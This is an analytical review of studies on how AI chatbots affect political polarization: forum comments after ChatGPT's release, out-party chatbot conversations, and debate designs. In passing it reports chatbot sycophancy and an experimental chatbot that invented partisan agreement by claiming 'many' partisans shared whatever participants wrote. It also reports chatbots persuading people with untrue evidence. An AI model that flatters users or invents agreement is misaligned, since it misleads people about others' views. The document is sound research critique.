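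This is an observational study, since nobody decided at random who would have ChatGPT. Everyone could use it from the same day, so there was no comparison group without it. The researchers used the previous year instead. They measured how comments changed from the three months before 30 November 2022 to the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

effect = (change after 30 November 2022) − (change after 30 November 2021)

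Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that happens every winter. But it isolates the effect of ChatGPT only if the forum would have changed in the same way in both years without ChatGPT, and no data can confirm that. A randomized experiment doesn't need this assumption, because other events affect the treatment and control groups equally.

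One important difference between the two years is that the United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, but had no national election in the autumn of 2021. The researchers also could not compare ChatGPT users directly with other people, because they did not know who used it.

### Did liberals and conservatives really move apart?

Wang and colleagues measured political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans used more often in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" moves a comment's score toward the liberal end, and "gas prices" moves it toward the conservative end. Because the score depends on vocabulary, a Democrat who defends a Democratic president's record on gas prices may score as conservative. At least half of the comments score exactly zero. The scores tended to lean the same way as seven other automated measures of political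 leaning, but even the closest match explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

The larger problem is the source of the apparent polarization. The table uses the study's estimates to show how each group's average slant differed from its autumn 2021 level. Positive numbers indicate a more conservative slant.

| Authors | Sept–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sept–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
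|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, both groups barely moved, and the distance between them shrank very slightly. Wang and colleagues still estimated an effect of about 0.003 for each group because they subtracted the change from a year earlier, when the two groups had moved toward each other. They acknowledge that this is polarization relative to the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence.

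The movement in 2021 may result from how the researchers sorted commenters. They classified people as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their comments from June to the start of December 2021, which include all the comments in the first column of the table. Suppose Carla rarely comments but happened to write about gas prices in October 2021. That comment both classifies her as conservative-leaning and raises her group's average for that autumn. In the winter she writes about other things, and her score falls back to zero. She seems more moderate, although her views haven't changed. By the autumn of 2022 her score has already fallen, so it doesn't fall again.

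This is regression to the mean, which would make the forum seem to polarize in 2022 even if ChatGPT had no effect. It should matter most for people with few comments or extreme scores, the groups with the largest estimated effects. The estimate for liberal-leaning authors who rarely commented is nearly four times as large as the one for frequent commenters.

Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to ChatGPT use, because infrequent commenters' texts became longer and more like AI writing. Again, these changes appear only in comparison with the year before. In the winter after ChatGPT's release, their comments were about as long as in the autumn, and a program for detecting AI text rated them slightly more human.

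The researchers also ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis with false release dates for ChatGPT. When they moved the date back by a year, the two groups seemed to move closer together by about 0.003 each, which is as large as the main effect. They conclude that the forum was not already polarizing before ChatGPT. But a sound method should find roughly no effect for a false date, and regression to the mean would produce this same reversal. The evidence that ChatGPT increased ideological polarization is therefore very weak.

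They attribute the supposed polarization to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what they are given. In their analysis, replies that seemed AI-written leaned toward the slant of the comment they answered. This finding depends on a detector that was bad at telling AI text from human text. It gave the median comment only a 17% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample predated ChatGPT.

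### A small fall in hostility

The finding on hostility is more reliable, because the researchers did not sort commenters by how hostile they were, and hostility actually fell in the winter after the release. The estimated effect is about 0.004 on a scale where the average comment scores 0.5. That is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.03, far too small for a forum reader to notice. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which was significant only at the looser 10% threshold. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a typical comment to the least toxic fifth. That comparison makes the change sound large because so many toxicity scores are close to zero that a tiny decrease moves a comment past many others.

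ChatGPT may not have caused the drop in hostility. Hostility fell more among frequent commenters, who showed the fewest signs of using ChatGPT, and it also fell in comments that the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms and that other people adapted. People may also have calmed down after the midterm elections, which would affect everyone whether or not they used AI. The placebo tests concern political slant, so they do not rule out the election as an explanation for the drop in hostility.

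Hostility also fell in replies to political allies. Among conservative-leaning authors, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. If partisan animosity had declined, replies to the other side should have improved more. Wang and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from comments whether the commenters became less hostile.

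## Does talking with a chatbot that speaks for the other party warm feelings toward it?

Talking with a chatbot that speaks for Republicans warms Democrats' feelings toward them, at least right after the conversation. The evidence comes from a July 2026 preprint by Lira Luttges and colleagues, who call such a conversation synthetic contact. Democrats who had one rated Republicans about 10 to 12 degrees warmer than did Democrats who chatted about cats and dogs. Republicans also warmed toward Democrats, but by less and in a study without a control group.

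It is less clear why the conversations worked. The researchers think participants learned that their opponents were less extreme than they had assumed, but other experiments have corrected such mistakes without reliably reducing animosity.

### A party label without a script

An out-party chatbot is instructed to speak as a supporter of the party opposing the participant's. The first system prompt in these studies was a few sentences long. It told GPT-4o that it was an American consumer who identified as a Democrat or a Republican, that people would ask about its beliefs, habits and preferences, and that it should answer honestly from that perspective in everyday language. The prompt did not mention the environment, the topic of the conversation, so the model had to rely on its training for the party's views on it.

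One Democrat asked the Republican chatbot about environmental policy. It answered that protecting the environment was important, but so were economic growth and jobs, and said it favoured clean energy without too much regulation. When another participant called traditional values closed-minded, the chatbot replied that family and faith mattered to many Republicans, but that not everyone in the party was dismissive of others.

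Participants were asked to learn how the other side thinks about environmental policy. In one experiment, they also played a nonpartisan policy researcher. Someone trying to learn can ask questions without having to defend a position, so the conversation is very different from a debate.

Lira Luttges and colleagues contrast their results with those of Santoro and Broockman, who found that political conversations between humans did not make people significantly warmer. They suggest that people find it easier to discuss disagreements with a machine because it can't judge them. But Santoro and Broockman's participants were not told to act as neutral researchers, so the task could explain the difference equally well. Testing this would require giving human pairs the same assignment and comparing the ratings.

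For their later experiments, the researchers switched to a newer model, GPT-5.2-mini, and wrote a longer prompt. They instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human, to use stories and humour, to show curiosity, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and to admit where its own party was wrong. The prompt still contained no positions on issues, but it described an unusually likeable opponent.

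### Three measurements of warmth

Three of the preprint's five studies measured out-party warmth immediately after a conversation. (The other two concern people's willingness to talk with the other side.)

| Study | Participants | Conversation | Out-party warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 248 Democrats, 252 Republicans | 10 minutes | 29.3 before, 33.7 after |
| Three groups | 679 Democrats | 10 minutes | 29.2, against 17.0 (cats and dogs) and 17.1 (Space Invaders) |
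| Longitudinal | 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes | 9.75 degrees above the cats-and-dogs group |

In the first study, every participant talked with an out-party chatbot and rated the other party before and after. Democrats warmed by 5.1 degrees and Republicans by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. 49% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans became warmer. Most of the others did not change, and the rest became colder.

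Participants also rated their own party about one degree lower afterwards. Affective polarization, the gap between their ratings of the two parties, fell from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans. Most of the drop came from higher ratings of the other party, so these participants resembled Anna more than Ben in the earlier example.

The first study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused the change. People might give a higher rating the second time because they have thought about the question or guessed what the researchers hope to find. Participants in the longitudinal study were also asked twice, and by a rough calculation the cats-and-dogs group became about one degree colder, so answering the question again probably doesn't make people warmer.

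The three-group experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned Democrats to the Republican chatbot or one of two controls. The Republican chatbot produced ratings about 12 degrees higher than either control (a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6), but the average of 29 was still well on the cold side of the thermometer.

The two control groups gave almost the same ratings, so chatting with an AI had no measurable effect of its own. Enjoying the chat therefore can't explain why the treatment group felt warmer toward the other party.

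However, neither control group had to think about Republicans. Perhaps trying to understand Republicans with an open mind would make Democrats warmer toward them even if they only read an article. Participants in the treatment group could also guess the purpose of the experiment more easily. A stricter control would give people the same researcher role and the same information about Republicans, but without a chatbot that speaks as a Republican.

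Uneven exclusions may also have biased the result. The researchers recruited 753 Democrats and excluded some under preregistered rules, such as one against switching browser tabs more than twice. This left 198 people in the treatment group, 244 in the cats-and-dogs group and 237 in the Space Invaders group. If the researchers assigned a third of the participants to each activity, they excluded about 53 people from the treatment group but only about 7 and 14 from the control groups. The treatment group would look too warm if the people excluded from it were especially hostile to Republicans.

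This could not explain the whole result. If all 53 had rated Republicans at zero, the treatment group's average would still have been 23, six degrees above the controls. The people who remained in the treatment group also described themselves as slightly more extreme than the control groups did, and more extreme participants tended to be colder toward Republicans.

The longitudinal study repeated the comparison with cats and dogs in May 2026, using a conversation half as long. The immediate effect was 9.75 degrees (d = 0.46), and the sample was large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Most of the effect had faded a week later.

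The two chatbots in this study differed in their prompts as well as their topics, although Lira Luttges and colleagues describe them as differing only in topic. The Republican chatbot had the longer prompt, which included instructions to be warm and fair, while the cats-and-dogs chatbot was instructed to look for points of disagreement. Some of the 9.75 degrees could come from the Republican chatbot's more courteous replies. The three-group experiment used the short prompt, so it gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of a party label alone.

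It is also unclear why Democrats warmed by only 5 degrees in the before-and-after study, which used the same short prompt, topic and length as the three-group experiment. People who have just rated Republicans at 20 may want to stay consistent with that answer, though participants in the longitudinal study also gave a rating beforehand and the effect there was nearly twice as large. The role of a nonpartisan researcher or differences between the samples may also have contributed. The studies differed in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

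All three studies rely on the feeling thermometer. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not test whether participants would accept an opponent as a neighbour or friend, or thought opponents more honest or intelligent. The conversations were also all about the environment, a topic on which Democrats turned out to have a lot to learn about Republicans.

### What Democrats got wrong about Republicans

In the before-and-after study, participants also rated six statements about green consumption, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then estimated how a typical supporter of the other party would answer.

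| | Average of their own answers | The other party's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 |

Democrats thought a typical Republican would disagree with the statements, but Republicans on average agreed with them. The real difference between the parties was 0.42 points. Republicans guessed Democrats' answers much more accurately.

The researchers measured each person's error as the distance between their guess and the other party's true average. The mean error fell from 1.19 to 0.80 after the conversation, an improvement of 0.39 points. For Democrats, it fell from 1.68 to 1.05, and for Republicans from 0.70 to 0.54. Democrats gained more mainly because they had further to go. (The Republicans' mean error was larger than the table suggests because some guessed too high and others too low, which cancels out in an average.)

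This study had no control group for the belief measure either, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the questions a second time, or from wanting to seem fair-minded after a pleasant exchange. The "true" average comes from 252 Republicans on a survey platform, who may care more about the environment than Republicans in general. The questions concern personal values and shopping. Someone can agree with every statement and still oppose environmental regulation, so Democrats may have learned little about what Republicans want the government to do.

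### Can an exaggerated chatbot teach people the truth?

Lira Luttges and colleagues found that the Democratic and Republican chatbots both took more extreme positions than the partisans they represented. Participants' beliefs still became more accurate because, according to the researchers, the chatbots only had to be less wrong than the participants.

A chatbot that misrepresents the average Republican position can still make a Democrat's guess about it more accurate. Suppose the Republican chatbot's position on the six questions corresponds to 3.0, while the real Republican average is 3.73. A Democrat who first guessed 2.16 and then moved halfway toward the chatbot's position would guess 2.58, which reduces the error from 1.57 to 1.15.

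The same kind of exaggeration could mislead a Republican. If the Democratic chatbot's position corresponds to 4.8, a Republican who had guessed 3.96 and moves halfway toward it ends at 4.38, slightly further from the real Democratic average of 4.15. The positions of 3.0 and 4.8 are invented, but they illustrate how an exaggerated chatbot helps people whose own picture is even more exaggerated and may harm people who were nearly right.

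On many topics, a chatbot may portray the other party less accurately than its user already does. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared language models' estimates of party positions with ANES data and with people's own guesses. The models exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans more than people did, except for a small version of Llama 3. A chatbot that exaggerates this way in conversation could make its user's beliefs less accurate. However, answering a survey question about Republicans is a different task from chatting as one, and models may be more moderate in conversation.

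*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found a different kind of exaggeration in one method of simulating partisans. The method closely reproduced the average difference in hostility between groups, but its Cohen's d values were over 50% larger than those for humans. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the spread of the answers, so the simulated partisans must have been too similar to one another. A user who talks with a chatbot playing one "typical" Republican may also learn nothing about how much Republicans differ.

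Models may also represent one party better than the other. In the same study's simulations with the model Mistral-Small, the distance between simulated and real answers was 0.080 for Democrats and 0.136 for Republicans, where 0 is a perfect match. The simulations used models without the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so the figures don't apply directly to GPT-4o. But the controlled experiments on warmth all used a Republican chatbot, and their results could depend on how the model portrays Republicans.

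Users may not notice when a chatbot is wrong. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which chatbots were far less persuasive when told not to use facts. The evidence that persuaded people was not always true. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating out-party chatbots against real survey data, which would reduce the risk of replacing one false picture of the other party with another.

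### Did better information make people warmer?

According to Lira Luttges and colleagues, synthetic contact works mainly through information. The chatbot contradicts a stereotype, the participant forms a more accurate belief about the other party, and they dislike it less because it seems less alien. Contact between humans would then work differently. According to the review described earlier, Pettigrew and Tropp's *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008), it works more by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy than by increasing knowledge.

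Participants' answers give this explanation some support. Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer, but the relationship is weak (r = 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Each point of improvement in accuracy went with about 3.5 degrees of extra warmth, and Democrats improved by 0.63 points on average. Even if the whole relationship is causal, more accurate beliefs would explain only about 2 of the 5 degrees by which Democrats warmed.

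The link between guessing the other party's values more accurately and feeling warmer toward it may not be causal. A Democrat who enjoyed the conversation might both rate Republicans more warmly and guess more generously about their values, and in this sample more generous guesses were usually more accurate.

The explanation fits Republicans even less well. Their feelings warmed by 3.5 degrees although they had few mistaken beliefs to correct, and changes in their beliefs were uncorrelated with changes in their warmth (r = −0.01). If the chatbot caused the warming, it must have done so in some other way.

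The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, score what the chatbots wrote in all 4,012 conversations from four of the studies. It rated the chatbot in each conversation from 1 to 5 on empathy, friendliness, and two measures of information: how far it contradicted stereotypes and how specific it was. The researchers had not preregistered this audit, so it was exploratory.

The largest difference was in contradicting stereotypes, where out-party chatbots averaged 2.83 and the cats-and-dogs chatbots 1.33. Differences in empathy and friendliness were much smaller. Out-party chatbots were slightly less specific than the controls.

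The scoring rules make the main comparison much less informative than it seems. Any chatbot that did not represent a social group scored a 1, so the cats-and-dogs chatbot's low score follows almost automatically from its topic. A score of 3 meant that a conversation was mixed or pointed clearly in neither direction, so the out-party chatbots' average of 2.83 does not show that they consistently contradicted stereotypes. When the researchers classified individual messages instead, 46% of the out-party chatbots' messages contradicted a stereotype and only 1.5% confirmed one. Most of the rest were irrelevant to stereotypes.

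In the audit, the cats-and-dogs chatbot from the three-group experiment scored about as high as the Republican chatbot on friendliness and slightly higher on empathy. It still produced no extra warmth toward Republicans, so a chatbot's friendliness is not enough to warm feelings toward the other party.

But friendliness may have a different effect when it comes from a supposed opponent. If a Democrat expects Republicans to be contemptuous, a polite Republican chatbot contradicts that expectation whatever it says about clean energy. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the chatbot's information from the effect of its manners. In experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), chatbots argued against participants' views in different communication styles, and the more receptive chatbots reduced hostile feelings toward opponents more.

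Comparing conversations within the treatment group does not answer the question, because participants influence what the chatbot writes. For example, the chatbot defended Republicans against the charge of closed-mindedness because a participant had made it. Curious people may draw out more surprising answers and also be more willing to change their minds. Fresh and Shin illustrate this problem with the therapist and the troll.

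The researchers also measured how closely each chatbot's messages matched the topics of the six belief questions. Democrats whose chatbot matched them more closely tended to gain more in accuracy (r = 0.19), but not noticeably more in warmth (r = 0.04). This suggests that Democrats learned from what the chatbot wrote, but offers little evidence that learning more about these topics made them warmer.

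A better test of the explanation is to change the beliefs of randomly chosen people and see whether their animosity changes too. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) did this in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, which reports preregistered experiments with 2,846 Americans. They changed participants' perceptions of the other party's demographics, policy attitudes and support for undemocratic practices, but none of these changes consistently affected partisan animosity.

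Dias and colleagues also followed 9,810 people over time and found that their perceptions of the other party changed a lot. They argue that such loosely held beliefs are unlikely to be an important cause of hostility. For many people, ordinary changes in these perceptions would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. Their review of 67 statistical tests from earlier research found only weak evidence that corrections work.

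Earlier findings were more encouraging. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) attribute part of people's hostility to misperceptions of the other party's voters. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes research by Ahler and Sood in which correcting false beliefs about who belongs to the other party reduced hostility. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot that corrected policy misperceptions also reduced animosity. Treatments that showed sympathetic opponents or stressed a common identity worked best, however.

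These results are consistent with the finding that synthetic contact makes Democrats warmer toward Republicans, but they make it less likely that corrected facts are the main reason. Unlike a list of survey results, a chatbot that speaks as a Republican also gives reasons, responds to questions and stays polite. Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates these effects by varying both whether the Republican chatbot contradicts or confirms stereotypes and whether it is friendly or cold.

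Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the role of surprise. They started from the idea that political contact matters most when it violates partisan expectations.

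## Does it matter whether the chatbot agrees, and which side the person argues?

Both choices matter, at least for how people feel right after the conversation. Kim and colleagues found that people warmed most toward the other party when a chatbot spoke for that party and agreed with the person it was talking to. In two other studies, people argued with a chatbot about an issue. In one, polarization fell more when people defended their own view than when they played devil's advocate. In the other, how polite the chatbot was affected people's feelings toward opponents, but not how far its arguments moderated their views. The effects were mostly small, and nobody can yet rank the designs because the three studies used such different comparison groups.

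### Separating party from opinion

Kim and colleagues used a two-by-two design to separate the effect of the party label from the effect of disagreement. The chatbot spoke either for the participant's own party or for the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | Agreeing co-partisan (expected) | Disagreeing co-partisan (surprising) |
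| Other party | Agreeing opponent (surprising) | Disagreeing opponent (expected) |

The researchers predicted that the two surprising conversations would reduce polarization most. Their reasoning, which they call expectation violation, is that people judge a stranger by the party label as long as the stranger fits it. A Republican who opposes Republican tariffs doesn't fit, so a Democrat may reconsider this person, and perhaps Republicans in general.

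The experiment ran in September 2025 with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans, about 500 for each type of chatbot. Participants chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. Two in five chose the economy. GPT-4.1 summarized each text in one sentence, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

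GPT-4.1 also served as the chatbot. In the agreeing-opponent group, its first message might begin, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." After at most four exchanges, participants answered the same questions again.

### Warmer toward opponents or cooler toward one's own side?

Before the conversation, participants rated their own side at 74.1 on average and the other side at 26.6, so affective polarization, the difference between the two ratings, was 47.5. The table shows how each group differed after the conversation from people who had talked with an agreeing co-partisan. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

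| Chatbot | Own-party warmth | Out-party warmth | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent | −1.03* | +4.27* | −5.29* |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | −2.28* | +0.86 | −3.12* |
| Disagreeing opponent | −0.74 | +2.28* | −3.02* |

With the agreeing opponent, about four-fifths of the fall in affective polarization came from greater warmth toward the other party, as in Anna's case earlier. The disagreeing co-partisan mostly made people cooler toward their own party, as in Ben's case, and did not reliably make them warmer toward the other. This conversation therefore reduced affective polarization without much affecting partisan animosity.

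Even the largest gain in warmth, 4.27 degrees, is small. Ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 23.8 degrees before the conversation, so the gain is a Cohen's d of about 0.18. In an exploratory analysis, the agreeing opponent raised warmth toward the other party by 5.7 degrees among Democrats and 2.7 among Republicans. The disagreeing co-partisan significantly reduced affective polarization only among Democrats.

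The numbers fit the researchers' prediction. If the party label and the disagreement worked independently, a disagreeing opponent would combine both effects and reduce affective polarization by about 8.4 points (5.29 + 3.12). The actual reduction was 3.02. Kim and colleagues also compared the average of the two surprising conversations with the average of the two expected ones:

(−5.29 − 3.12) / 2 − (0 − 3.02) / 2 ≈ −2.7

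The surprising conversations thus reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more, a significant difference. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, but their original plan included a nearly equivalent test of whether the effect of one factor depends on the other.

Another possible explanation is that people simply feel warmer toward a group when its representative agrees with them. They would then like the other party more after talking with an agreeing opponent and their own party less after talking with a disagreeing co-partisan. Surprise would produce the same pattern, so the effects on affective polarization in this design can't separate the two explanations. One test would be to look at people who already expected the other party to agree with them on their issue. If surprise is what matters, talking with an agreeing opponent should do little to warm them toward the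 other party.

Participants rated both surprising chatbots below the midpoint of a scale for how accurately the chatbot represented its party. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have taken these chatbots less seriously, in which case a more believable one would have a larger effect.

### The comparison group also talked politics

All of these figures are differences from a political conversation with an agreeing co-partisan, which may itself change affective polarization. For example, people may enjoy hearing their own side confirm their views, and this could raise polarization. If it did so by 2 points, the agreeing opponent would reduce polarization by only about 3.3 points compared with no conversation, and the disagreeing opponent by 1. If the agreeing co-partisan instead lowers polarization, the reductions compared with no conversation are larger than those in the table. Every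 group had a political conversation, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of talking to the agreeing co-partisan.

Kim and colleagues chose this baseline because people mostly discuss politics with supporters of their own party who share their views. It also meant that everyone did the same task, so participants could not easily tell which answers the researchers hoped to get from their group. That was easier to guess in the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues. But because the baselines differ, the 4 degrees in this study and the 10 to 12 degrees in theirs measure different effects.

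### Many people missed the disagreement

After the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Of those who talked with an agreeing co-partisan, 96.5% were right, compared with 62.8% of those who talked with a disagreeing opponent and 53.6% of those who talked with a disagreeing co-partisan.

When the researchers limited the analysis to the 1,456 people who had recognized the chatbot's stance, the disagreeing opponent no longer had a significant effect. Its reduction in affective polarization shrank from 3.02 to 1.81 points, and the gain in out-party warmth shrank from 2.28 to 0.72 degrees. The agreeing opponent's effect on affective polarization grew to 6.15 points, while the disagreeing co-partisan's stayed at 3.09.

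Kim and colleagues suspect that the disagreeing opponent seemed to work partly because they had instructed it to stay civil. Another instruction may also have helped. Without extra guidance, the model tended to give in to participants, so the researchers wrote a longer prompt for the disagreeing chatbots. In it, they explained that people underestimate how much they agree with the other party, instructed the chatbot to correct this misperception, and mentioned Republicans who accept that humans cause climate change. They gave the agreeing chatbots no such instructions. A disagreeing opponent may therefore have spent part of the conversation showing how moderate its party can be.

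The robustness check also has a weakness, because it removes 37% of the people who talked with a disagreeing opponent but only 3.5% of the comparison group. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees that the groups are similar. If the friendliest participants were the ones who overlooked the disagreement, removing them would make the chatbot look less effective than it was. The gun experiment had a similar problem with people who left early. The effect of a disagreeing opponent is uncertain, and the check doesn't prove that there is none.

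### Beliefs about the parties and views on the issue

The agreeing opponent also had the largest effect on perceived issue polarization, which averaged 49.5 points beforehand. Compared with the agreeing co-partisan, the agreeing opponent reduced it by 9.64 points, the disagreeing co-partisan reduced it by 4.62, and the disagreeing opponent had no significant effect (0.93).

The two reductions came about differently. People who talked with an agreeing opponent placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position than the comparison group did. People who talked with a disagreeing co-partisan placed their own party 5.4 points further from themselves. Both groups came to see the parties as closer together, but neither became significantly warmer toward the other side. This fits Dias and colleagues' finding that changing how people see the other party doesn't reliably reduce animosity.

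Participants' beliefs did not necessarily become more accurate, because the agreeing chatbot opponent endorsed whatever they wrote and claimed that "many" Republicans or Democrats shared the view, whether or not many did. A company that used such a chatbot outside a study would have to decide whether to let it invent agreement.

None of the chatbots significantly changed participants' policy attitudes compared with an agreeing chatbot. The researchers measured extremity as the distance between each person's agreement with their own statement and the midpoint of 50. The three estimates ranged from 1.4 points more moderate to 1.1 points more extreme. Disagreement did not moderate people's views more than agreement did, but the study doesn't show how either compares with not talking to a chatbot.

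Some participants may have been persuaded more than the overall average shows. Among people who had chosen an issue other than the economy, those who talked with a co-partisan who disagreed with them ended 2.8 points closer to the middle than the comparison group. This was one of many exploratory results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Defending a view or playing devil's advocate

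Classroom debates often require students to argue for the side they oppose. Earlier studies found that this made students' opinions less polarized, and research on persuasion suggests this is because people are often more persuaded by arguments they come up with themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether arguing for the opposing side has the same effect when the other debater is a chatbot. They predicted that it would, but found the opposite.

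The researchers told participants that they were collecting diverse opinions to train AI. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1, at a party and had to take the opposite side. The issue was voting by mail, trade unions, oil and gas drilling, or the policies of the federal public health agency.

| Role | Participant argues for | Chatbot argues for |
|---|---|---|
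| Congruent | Their own view | The opposing view |
| Incongruent | The opposing view | The participant's own view |

For example, a woman who thinks all voters should be able to vote by mail would defend that view in the congruent role while the chatbot attacks it. In the incongruent role, the chatbot would defend voting by mail and she would have to find objections. She encounters both sides either way, but switching roles changes both the arguments she writes and the arguments she reads.

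The chatbot also used one of two styles. In a debate, it kept trying to win and used phrases like "No offense, but...". In a discussion, it looked for common ground and used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing...". Some participants could earn a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it a blind spot, but the bonus did not improve their feelings toward opponents.

In total, 469 people talked with the chatbot, for a median of about 16 minutes. Another 58 wrote an essay without AI, either for or against their own view.

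The main outcome was the gap between how favourably participants judged people who agreed with them on the issue and how favourably they judged people who disagreed. The researchers also measured whether participants moved toward the opposing position. In the table, a positive d means that the first group's gap shrank more, or that its members moved further toward the opposing position.

| Comparison | Gap in feelings | Own position |
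|---|---|---|
| Congruent or incongruent chat | d = 0.21 (p = 0.008) | d = 0.20 (p = 0.021) |
| Congruent chat or essay for own view | d = 0.33 (p = 0.058) | d = 0.43 (p = 0.017) |
| Incongruent chat or essay against own view | No improvement with the chatbot (p = 0.681) | No significant difference |

Defending one's own view worked better than playing devil's advocate. Among people who defended their own view, the gap shrank about as much after debates (0.34 standard deviations) as after discussions (0.27), although Zhu and colleagues had worried that debating would harden their views. Style mattered only for people who argued the opposing side, for whom discussions reduced the gap more than debates (d = 0.26, p = 0.021).

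The empathy scores may help explain why devil's advocacy had disappointing results. Participants were asked how well they had understood the other side's perspective during the task. People who defended their own view against the chatbot scored much higher than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.74). But people who argued against their own view with the chatbot scored lower than those who did so in an essay (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to reconsider an opinion while an eloquent chatbot is defending it.

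The chatbot persuaded people in the congruent role to some extent, but persuasion explains little of the change in feelings. In the researchers' analysis, only 15% of the congruent role's advantage was consistent with people liking opponents more because they had moved toward the opponents' position. The rest may come from the chatbot's openness or from corrected stereotypes, but the study didn't test these separately.

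The comparison between the two roles is the most reliable of these results, because it concerns the main outcome and includes all 469 people who used the chatbot. The comparisons with essays depend on 58 writers, split between two tasks. Writing an essay also involves no conversation, so even a clear difference would not show whether the AI or the conversation itself was responsible. The researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests, and several are just below 0.05.

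Of the people in the incongruent role, 17.3% never argued the side they had been given. The researchers rightly kept them in the analysis, since removing them would have left a group of unusually willing devil's advocates. Including them may make the role look less effective than it is for people who actually perform it.

### The same arguments, with and without courtesy

In the studies reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbots never agreed with participants about politics. Hruschka and Appel varied how the chatbots disagreed. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and it did not claim to support a party.

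Each participant rated their position on four issues: aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then explained their view on the issue where it was most extreme, and GPT-4o-mini replied in one of these ways:

- The unreceptive chatbot argued against the view in firm, direct language and avoided phrases that signal openness.
- The receptive chatbot also argued against it, but hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's points.
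- The listening chatbot did the same and ended its messages with active listening, mainly by asking questions.
- The control chatbot had a pleasant conversation about the participant's experiences with firefighters.

Participants had to send at least six messages. The first experiment, in January 2025, included 508 Democrats and Republicans and used all four chatbots. The second, in February, included 527 people chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender, race and ethnicity. It left out the receptive chatbot, which had not differed clearly from the listening one.

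Hruschka and Appel measured participants' feelings toward a person who disagreed with them on the issue, using a feeling thermometer and ratings of six traits, such as selfishness and intelligence. They also measured how far participants' positions were from the middle of the scale. The table combines both experiments. A positive d means that feelings improved more, or positions moved more toward the middle, after talking with the first chatbot.

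| Comparison | Thermometer | Trait ratings | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening or control | d = 0.23 | d = 0.31 | d = 0.27 |
| Listening or unreceptive | d = 0.55 | d = 0.31 | No significant difference |

The unreceptive chatbot's counterarguments moderated people's positions as much as the listening chatbot's did (d = 0.28 compared with the control). Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues similarly found that tone did not affect persuasion. The chatbots' effect was modest, roughly 0.3 points on a scale where the most extreme position is 5 points from the middle. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their positions moved.

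The chatbot's courtesy did affect how people felt about opponents. On the feeling thermometer, the listening chatbot's advantage over the unreceptive one was more than twice its advantage over the firefighter chat, so the unreceptive chatbot must have left people colder toward opponents than the firefighter chat did, by a d of about 0.3. The trait ratings don't show this harm, so it may depend on the measure.

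The receptive chatbot without active listening did no better than the firefighter chat on either measure of feelings, though it did better than the unreceptive chatbot. It seems to have avoided the harm of a curt argument without making feelings any warmer. The questions used in active listening may have improved feelings, but the first experiment found no clear difference between the two receptive chatbots.

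People who talked with the listening chatbot also used more receptive language themselves than those who talked with the unreceptive one (d = 0.61). In the second experiment, participants then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, and the two groups no longer differed in how receptive their language was.

### What the three studies have in common

The experiments overlap less than their topics suggest.

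| | Kim and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Hruschka and Appel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | The chatbot's party and stance | The participant's side and the chatbot's style | The chatbot's manners |
| Main comparison | Agreeing co-partisan | The other role, or an essay | Chat about firefighters, or an unreceptive chatbot |
| Feelings toward | Democrats and Republicans | People who agree or disagree on the issue | A person who disagrees on the issue |
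| Participants' own views | No significant change | Moved toward the other side when defending their own | Became less extreme |

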